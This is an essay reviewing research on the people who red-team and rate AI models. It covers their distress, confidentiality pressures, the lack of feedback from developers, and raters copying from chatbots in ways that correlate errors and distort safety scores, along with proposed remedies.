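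Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that red-teaming may be harder on people than content moderation, because a red-teamer has to play the attacker and help create harmful material. They did no interviews themselves, but cite earlier ones in which red-teamers reported guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts. They also cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants who gave electric shocks to a virtual woman showed physical signs of stress, although they knew she wasn't real. The stress was weaker, but still measurable, when she communicated only by text.

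However, Pendse and colleagues report that the crowdworkers in Anthropic's study felt positive about their tasks. The harm probably depends a good deal on the subject and on how long people do the work.

Distress is a reason to protect reviewers whether or not it affects their verdicts, and these studies don't measure whether it does. Distress seems likely to affect the overall scores even if each person's judgment stays the same. If the people most disturbed by violent images leave, those who remain may rate the same images as less severe, and the developer could mistake the lower severity scores for a sign that the model is safer.

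### Confidentiality and the next contract

Practitioners in *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* broadly accepted confidentiality agreements as a condition of seeing unfinished models. But contracted red-teamers said the agreements discouraged them from speaking publicly about safety. They often chose not to mention a problem even to the company that had hired them, because discussing it under contract might prevent them from writing about it later.

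People bound by strict confidentiality agreements may refuse to be interviewed or leave out their most serious examples, which would make conditions look better than they are. But people with a grievance may be keener to talk, and nobody can tell from the transcripts which effect is larger. Outsiders who test without a contract can speak more freely, but they often lack legal protection.

Dependence on the developer for future work is harder to document. An academic who had red-teamed for several companies called the arrangement mutually beneficial, but said that she didn't need the money, while others rely on these temporary jobs, which come without benefits. Both testers whose managers wanted the attacks to stop or fail worked for outsourcing firms. The pressure may come from these firms' need for repeat business, but in-house staff also have reasons to please their managers.

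A policy expert suggested paying red-teamers from public and philanthropic funds to remove the conflict of interest. Researchers would need to have reviewers with each type of funding score the same outputs to find out how much the conflict matters. Until then, it seems reasonable to treat financial dependence as a risk, though its size is unknown.

### Not hearing back

*Red Teaming in the Public Interest* reports that companies rarely told consultants how they had acted on the consultants' findings. An expert in auditing algorithms who took part in a red-teaming exercise never learned what changed as a result. The developer said only that it might use the prompts to update its safety filters.

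Some of this silence has practical causes. A responsible-AI practitioner explained that a company can't write a policy based on one strange output, so its staff look for similar ones and then slowly decide what to call the problem. By the time the company has decided what to do, the tester's contract may well have ended.

Without feedback, a tester who reports 20 failures doesn't know which were real, which were duplicates and which the developer already knew about, and may make the same mistakes in the next exercise. But telling testers only which findings the developer used could mislead them. A developer may ignore a correct finding because the fix is expensive, and testers would then learn its priorities rather than better judgment. It would be more useful to tell them separately whether staff could reproduce the failure, whether staff agreed about its severity and whether it was fixed.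 The staff's view of severity would still be an opinion, on the kind of question that divided the three psychiatrists.

In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) draw on cybersecurity to recommend that organisations track every issue, rank it by risk, act on it and check that the fix hasn't caused new problems. They argue that without these steps, red-teaming is merely a performance. They don't test whether the steps improve the testers' later work.

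### When reviewers ask a chatbot

Reviewers who are short of time can also hand the work to an AI model. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on keystrokes and a classifier trained to recognise AI-written text. In a follow-up on a similar task, the estimate was about 30%. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, surveyed participants on an online research platform, and 34% said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions.

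All these figures are for writing tasks, where a chatbot saves the most effort. Raters who only have to click a score from 0 to 4 have less to gain from using one, but tired raters may use a chatbot if they are asked for written reasons. Self-reports probably understate chatbot use, since some people won't admit to it.

Chatbot use undermines the assumption that reviewers err independently, because two people who have never met can copy the same mistake from the same chatbot. Suppose each rater working alone is right 80% of the time, and so is a popular chatbot. A majority vote of eleven independent raters would be right about 99% of the time. If each rater instead copied the chatbot on a random third of the outputs, the vote would be right only about 92% of the time.

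If each rater copies the chatbot more than 37.5% of the time, fewer than half of them can be expected to reach the right verdict when the chatbot is wrong. A very large crowd would then repeat all the chatbot's mistakes and be right 80% of the time, no more often than one rater working alone. The raters would also agree with one another more often. If the developer's model grader is the same chatbot or a closely related model, a developer who checks it against these raters would partly be checking it against itself.

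Red-teamers can have this problem when they write attacks. One tester in the Chinese study found that ChatGPT could turn a single piece of misinformation into many good variants, and his whole team adopted the method. The small team could then produce far more material, but the variants probably shared ChatGPT's blind spots.

### Remedies, and which of them researchers have tested

Chatbot use by workers is the problem with the most direct evidence for a remedy. In the follow-up to the 2023 study, asking workers not to use a language model and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut estimated use by about half. These measures are worthwhile, but roughly one worker in seven still used a model. Workers can also get around a block on pasting by retyping the text.

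Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues (2026) propose several aids for red-teamers in *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation*, the description of their workshop at CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction. The aids include libraries of scenarios, prompts that assign the tester a role, and ways of calibrating automated tests against human expertise. The description reports no trials. There is some evidence for related methods, as Ren and colleagues cite a study by Dominique and others in which prompt templates improved non-experts' performance. One well-understood way to calibrate automated tests is to correct their results statistically using a random sample of expert labels.

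Assigned roles need more caution. They may help testers think of attacks they wouldn't otherwise try, but Pendse and colleagues worry most about the effects of playing a malicious person for hours. They recommend giving red-teamers more secure jobs and teaching them "de-roling", a routine actors use to step out of character after a performance. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* lists simpler measures, such as content warnings, breaks, mood monitoring and letting people choose or refuse topics. These ideas come largely from other occupations, and neither paper tests them on red-teamers.

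Letting raters refuse topics seems right even without a trial, but it changes who does the judging. If everyone who finds a topic upsetting declines it, the remaining raters may be more tolerant than the original group. The developer should record how many raters opted out of each topic and have the rest score some outputs that the full group has already scored.

Ren and colleagues want red-teaming to begin early in development, when changes cost less and testers are less likely to seem like a threat to the release. They also want testers to learn more about users. When asked whom they were protecting, interviewees gave vague and inconsistent answers, from teenagers to the customers of a shopping site. Testing the effect of an earlier start would be hard, because a company develops each product only once. But a company could address one problem the testers described without waiting for more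 research, by having them report to someone who isn't responsible for the release date.
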